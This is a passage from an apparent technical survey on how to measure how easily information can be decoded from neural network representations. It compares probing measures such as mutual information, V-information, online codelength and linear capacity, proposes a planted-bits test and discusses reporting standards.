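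The size of a group of features also affects its measured contribution. Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, which is also the number of acoustic features, and the word vectors' contribution to wav2vec2 fell to about 57 percent of its original value. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than comparisons between features.

### Which disagreements better estimation would remove

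Some disagreements about the best layer arise because several layers score almost equally and noise determines which ranks first. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that picks four layers for judging when a model has reasoned long enough to stop. Ten runs chose sets of layers with little overlap, yet the resulting probes performed almost equally well. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that reporting the highest-scoring layer inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, compared with choosing the layer on separate data. Differences that small are weak evidence that one layer is better than another. In the J-lens study by Dimofte and colleagues, the loudest layer was also among a group of similarly good layers but was not always the best. In such cases, reporting a range of layers would be more accurate.

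Some disagreements between measures come from a bad choice of units. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". After 4,000 training steps, average accuracy across the layers of the language model OLMo-2 1B was about 95 percent and stayed there. He then added noise to the representations until accuracy fell below 60 percent. Late layers tolerated roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large, which made the same noise relatively smaller. After he rescaled the noise to match each layer, the difference fell to about twofold. The remaining difference could be real, since accuracy near its ceiling can't show how wide a margin separates the classes.

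The amount of data affects the ranking partly because probes are hard to estimate from few examples. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) studies probes for detecting a model's false statements. In it, a probe limited to three directions beat ordinary logistic regression with up to 200 labelled examples, but logistic regression won with 500 or more. More labels would give a more reliable ranking of the best achievable results. But someone with only 200 labels needs the ranking at 200, which may still differ from the final one, as it did for the digit representations, whose order reversed with more data.

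The choice of decoder family can also look more important than it is. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) reports that a linear model did worse than chance in the later layers. The paper attributes this to the labels having become nonlinear there, and uses a nonlinear classifier for its main analysis. But a linear model can always ignore its input and score at chance, so a result below chance suggests that it also fitted badly. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. Better training would fix a poor fit, but linear and nonlinear probes would still disagree about the exclusive-or, because they measure different things.

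Differences in how the measures use a baseline would also remain even with perfect estimates. Subtracting the baseline's score and conditioning on the baseline would still give different results whenever a layer has lost information that the baseline contains, and selectivity on Hewitt and Liang's control task would still depend on how easily a probe can identify the word from the layer.

When two properties are correlated, finding out which one a probe detects requires examples in which they differ. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe that seems to locate the object the robot should pick up. If that object was a red mug throughout training, the probe may have learned only to locate the red mug. The paper uses "weak decodability" for success on new examples of the same kind, and "strong decodability"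 for success, without retraining, after someone changes the relevant part of the input. More scenes in which the target is the red mug would make the measurement of weak decodability more precise, but only a scene with a different target could show whether the probe locates the target or the mug.

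## What an accepted measure would have to do

The failures described so far suggest that a standard measure of decodability should do six things. Each is easy to accept on its own, but no current measure does all six, and some conflict with each other.

### Six requirements

A score should be reported with the kind of probe that produced it, how the probe learned, and how many labelled examples it learned from. The representations of handwritten digits can't be ranked without specifying the number of examples, because adding more reversed their order. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that online codelength also depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate penalty for a complex model.

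The source of the examples can matter as much as their number. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) probed one layer of Google's Gemma 3 for three concepts, such as whether a situation is high-stakes. Probes trained on the same kind of data as the test all scored 0.98, so the lower scores of probes trained on synthetic text came from the text rather than the layer. In an older example from Lee and colleagues, GloVe word embeddings solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but under 30 percent in a larger one.

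The score also needs a unit that allows comparison. Accuracy is a poor choice because always guessing the most common label is far more accurate for some properties than for others. Bits work well for comparing layers on the same labels, but comparing properties or datasets also requires a baseline and a ceiling. Belinkov calls the ceiling a "skyline" and lists three ways to set it: human performance, the best published result, or a dedicated model trained on the raw input. If the baseline recovers 0.5 bits, a layer 1.1 and the skyline 1.3, the layer achieves 75 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline.

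Rotating a layer, or multiplying all its activations by the same number, should leave the score unchanged, because the next layer's weights can undo either change. Rotations also occur in practice. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may represent the same feature in different directions at different stages of training, so a probe trained at one stage does worse at another. A fair comparison therefore requires a new probe at each stage. Rescaling can still distort a new probe's score. Dividing the activations by ten makes each step of plain gradient descent change a linear probe's predictions about a hundredth as much, so the online codelength rises unless the learning rate rises too.

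A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because a simpler classifier can do better. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), the best probe on a multilingual model classified Arabic questions with 85.7 percent accuracy, but two classifiers that saw only weighted word counts reached 90.9 and 97.4 percent. In English, the probe reached 97.3 percent and the two classifiers reached 83.6 and 80.9. A comparison with a baseline may also hold for only one dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect unsafe requests, scoring them by how often they rank an unsafe request above a safe one. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, and the best classifier based on the words alone scored 0.728. On requests from other authors, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

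If a measure's estimation error were known, researchers could tell which differences deserve an explanation. Linear probes on ELMo's two layers identified parts of speech with 97.2 and 96.6 percent accuracy. If each figure came from a separate sample of independent words, each sample would need about 6,400 words to bring the 95 percent margin of error for the difference down to 0.6 percentage points. Testing both layers on the same words usually requires fewer. This margin covers only new words from the same source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency were less accurate on other collections of text, apparently because they relied on clues such as the topic.

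Finally, a measure should give the right answer where the answer is known. Mutual information fails this test on the exclusive-or example, and part of the codelength fails it on untrained networks. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) split the codelength into the bits that describe the probe and the bits that describe the labels. The probe's share was generally lowest for networks with random weights, so ranking networks by that share alone would generally put untrained ones first. The share is probably low because a probe that learns little takes few bits to describe.

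### How the main measures compare

In the exclusive-or example, representation A holds two bits, and representation B holds the same two bits and their exclusive-or, Y. The last column shows whether Y counts as easier to read from B than from A under the measure.

| Measure | Decoder and data budget | Unit | Unchanged by rotation and overall scale | Baseline | Estimation error | B ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
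| Mutual information | Both unlimited | Bits | Yes | Optional | Lower bound only | No |
| Binned or noisy information | Neither | Bits, for a given bin width or noise level | No | Optional | Needs many samples | Sometimes |
| Linear probe with control task | Decoder | Percentage points | Depends on training | Yes | Test-set margin | Yes |
| V-information | Decoder | Bits | Yes, for linear probes with no weight penalty | Conditional version | Loose bound | Depends on V |
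| Online codelength | Both | Bits, for a given dataset size | Depends on training | Optional | Spread across seeds | Depends on the probe |
| Surplus description length | Decoder and target loss | Bits, for a given target | Depends on training | Optional | Theorem on the data needed | Depends on the probe |
| Linear manifold capacity | Linear decoder | Groups per dimension | Yes | Value for unstructured points | No guarantee for new examples | Yes |
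| Jacobian lens | Later layers, no labels | Probability of listed words | Yes, if later layers compensate | None | Not part of the method | Depends on the network |

Codelength is marked "depends on the probe" because the counting table and a linear probe give different results. The counting table, used earlier to calculate a codelength by hand, treats every distinct representation as an unrelated symbol. A and B each have four distinct rows, so sending 28 labels takes 12 bits with either. A linear probe would need far fewer bits with B.

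Whether rotation affects a trained probe depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent starting from zero weights, rotating the data rotates the weights too and leaves every prediction unchanged. Adam, a popular alternative, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its results depend on the axes. Rescaling each entry to a variance of one also makes the results depend on the axes, although it removes the effect of overall scale.

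Noisy information ranks B above A only because it gives higher scores for spare copies. Linear capacity also gets the order right, but for a better reason, which is that a flat boundary can separate the two values of Y in B. With the bits written as −1 and 1, the capacity for Y is 1 in A and about 1.24 in B.

### Why invariance to every reversible map rules out ease

Mutual information stays the same under every reversible map, not just rotation and rescaling. No measure with this property can capture how easily information can be decoded, because that depends on how the network encodes it.

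Suppose m(R,Y) is such a measure. Take two layers, R₁ = f₁(X) and R₂ = f₂(X), that both keep all inputs distinct. Each value of R₁ identifies one input, and that input has one value of R₂. The map g = f₂ ∘ f₁⁻¹ therefore turns R₁ into R₂ and is reversible, so

m(R₂,Y) = m(g(R₁),Y) = m(R₁,Y)

for every property Y. All such layers get the same score, and so does the raw text.

Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two bits, X₁ and X₂. The map g(X₁, X₂) = (X₁, Y) is reversible, because X₂ is the exclusive-or of X₁ and Y. A linear probe can get no information about Y from (X₁, X₂), but it can copy Y directly from (X₁, Y). A measure that g leaves unchanged must give both pairs the same score. Requiring the measure to be unchanged only under smooth reversible maps would still force equal scores, because in two or more dimensions such a map can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set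 of the same size.

A useful measure must therefore change under some reversible maps. It stays the same under the maps that the decoder is assumed to undo without added difficulty. For an unrestricted linear probe, these include every reversible linear map. For a linear probe penalized for large weights, they include rotations but not maps that shrink one direction. Either choice favours some decoders over others, and no experiment can show which is correct. Researchers would have to agree on a convention, much as chemists agree on a temperature and pressure at which to report the volume of a gas.

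Other requirements conflict as well:

- **Scale and limited precision.** Shrinking one direction to a tenth of its size makes no difference to an ideal linear reader but a large difference to one with noise or few examples. A measure can ignore the overall scale of a layer, but it can't ignore the relative scale of its directions and still describe the second reader.
- **A single number and a data budget.** If two learning curves cross, one representation is better with few labels and the other with many. Any single number is wrong for one of those budgets.
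- **Realistic decoders and known error.** The error bound for V-information gets looser as the decoder family becomes more flexible. A decoder that resembles a transformer's later layers therefore comes with a weaker guarantee than a linear probe.

### Planting a property of known difficulty

Even a convention needs testing, because a measure may fail to do what it promises. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that neuroscientists should vet their methods on artificial networks, where they can check the conclusions directly. Measures of decodability allow a stricter test, because a researcher can plant the answer:

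1. Save the representations that one layer of a frozen network produces for a large set of texts.
2. Append 20 random bits to each representation, then rotate the result so that no single entry holds a bit.
3. Define four properties: a copy of one planted bit, the exclusive-or of two, and the parity of three and of four. As a control, add a random label that the representation doesn't contain.
4. Apply each measure at several dataset sizes and with several random seeds, and count how often it recovers the planted order.
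5. Repeat the test on rotated and rescaled copies, which should get the same scores.

Separate versions could shrink the planted directions or flip some of the bits. Flipping also reduces the information itself.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the number of bits in a parity in a similar way, to control how available a feature is to a network. For the planted bits, some of the scores can be worked out in advance:

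| Bits combined | Mutual information | V-information, logistic regression | V-information, with products of pairs added | Codelength, parity learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.2 |

All figures are in bits. The parity learner is given the positions of the 20 bits but not which of them matter. It gives each set size from one to four bits the same total probability, divided equally among the sets of that size. Once it has enough examples to rule out every wrong set, the total codelength is the logarithm of one over the right set's starting probability. For a set of two bits, that is log₂(4 × 190), or 9.6.

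Only the last column recovers the whole order, because the learner gives small sets higher probability. If it gave all 2²⁰ possible sets equal probability, every property would take 20 bits and the order would disappear. So the planted order is also a convention. *Sometimes less is more* lists several competing definitions of a simple feature from earlier work, including a feature that a small model can learn, one whose decision boundary has few linear pieces, and one that a linear probe can read before training. A planted test can show that a measure fails by its own standard, but it can't settle which standard to adopt.

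Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, ran an experiment close to this one. They generated sequences of ten numbers and chose four features that they expected to differ in difficulty. They then measured the online codelength of each on 200,000 sequences, averaged over three seeds:

| Feature | Codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 |
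| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match anywhere | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397.64 |

The differences are large, but the last two codes failed to compress the labels, which would take only 200 kilobits to send without any model. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks. The classifier also learned its own representations during the test, whereas a probe works on frozen ones. The published averages come from a single dataset size, so it is unclear whether the order holds at others.

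The experiment included an independent check. Lovering and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each of four features, using data in which every example with the feature also contained an unreliable clue, the number 2. They then mixed in varying numbers of counterexamples, which contained the clue but not the feature. The clue was about as easy to extract as one of the features, the number 1, and far easier than the other three. The classifier trained to detect the number 1 ignored the clue once counterexamples made up just 0.1 percent of its training data, but the one trained to detect a match between the first and last numbers kept relying on the clue even with many counterexamples.

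They found the same pattern in 20 datasets of English sentences. A model needed fewer counterexamples when the true feature was easier to extract relative to the clue, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. This is good evidence that codelength captures something about ease of learning, but weaker evidence that it is better than simpler scores, because a measure based on validation loss gave similar overall trends. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that description length also predicted, on partly synthetic data, which features a learner would rely on at different dataset sizes.

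### How surveys judge probing

In a 2021 review, published in a journal in 2022, Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about a representation's quality "seem difficult to make", but was more optimistic about relative claims, such as how extractable a property is, because controls and metrics had improved. Belinkov advised researchers to set upper and lower bounds and to choose further measures according to their goals. Belinkov also noted that few studies had examined how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results, which later work has begun to do.

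In 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* named two main challenges for probing. Researchers need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts, and probes detect correlations rather than causes. The survey mentions information-theoretic probing only as one of several kinds.

Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey goes further and sets out six standards: using control tasks, using simple probes, testing causal relevance, keeping encoding separate from causation, reporting trends across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the analysis with different seeds and data splits. These standards cover the baseline and part of the estimation error. They don't specify a unit, a dataset size or a test with a known answer, so two studies could follow all six and still produce scores that can't be compared.

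The survey also lists comparing "encoding strength across layers" as an appropriate use of probes. That is reasonable when the difference is large. But for close cases such as ELMo's two layers, the result depends on the measure, and the six standards don't include a rule for choosing one.

### The case against a single standard

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the purpose of a study should determine the probe, and they distinguish five purposes:

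- To find out whether a property is predictable at all, use a decoder with no limits.
- To compare two sets of features, predict the representation from each set and see which explains more.
- To find targets for a causal intervention, use a probe in either direction, with no particular limit on its complexity.
- To find out whether later parts of the network could use a property, choose a decoder that resembles them, or measure description length.
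- To discover how the network organises a property, treat the form of the probe as the hypothesis.

Whitney and colleagues similarly concede that validation accuracy may be a better choice than their own measures when no more data will ever be available, and that mutual information may be better when data is free and unlimited. They also cite one study in which linear probe scores were largely uncorrelated with accuracy on small datasets, and another in which the scores didn't predict how well a representation transferred to other tasks.

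This argues strongly against a single decoder, but less strongly against a shared standard. The first three purposes don't require a measure of ease. The other two do, and researchers pursuing either would still benefit from being able to compare their results with other people's.

A standard could specify what researchers report instead of naming one correct decoder. For example, every study could publish learning curves for a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of a set size, along with curves for a baseline and a skyline. The dataset sizes and training procedure would be the same for both probes and across studies. An engineer with 200 labeled examples could then read the curves at that dataset size, and a researcher interested in linear structure could look at the gap between the two probes. Someone studying an attention head could add a curve for a probe with the same structure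 as the head.

The curves would show where they cross, but when they do, they would not determine which layer is easiest to read. They would be quick to compute. Whitney and colleagues' software produces a set of curves in about two minutes on one graphics processor, and their large part-of-speech experiment took about an hour. It would be harder to persuade researchers to use the same probes, dataset sizes and baselines.
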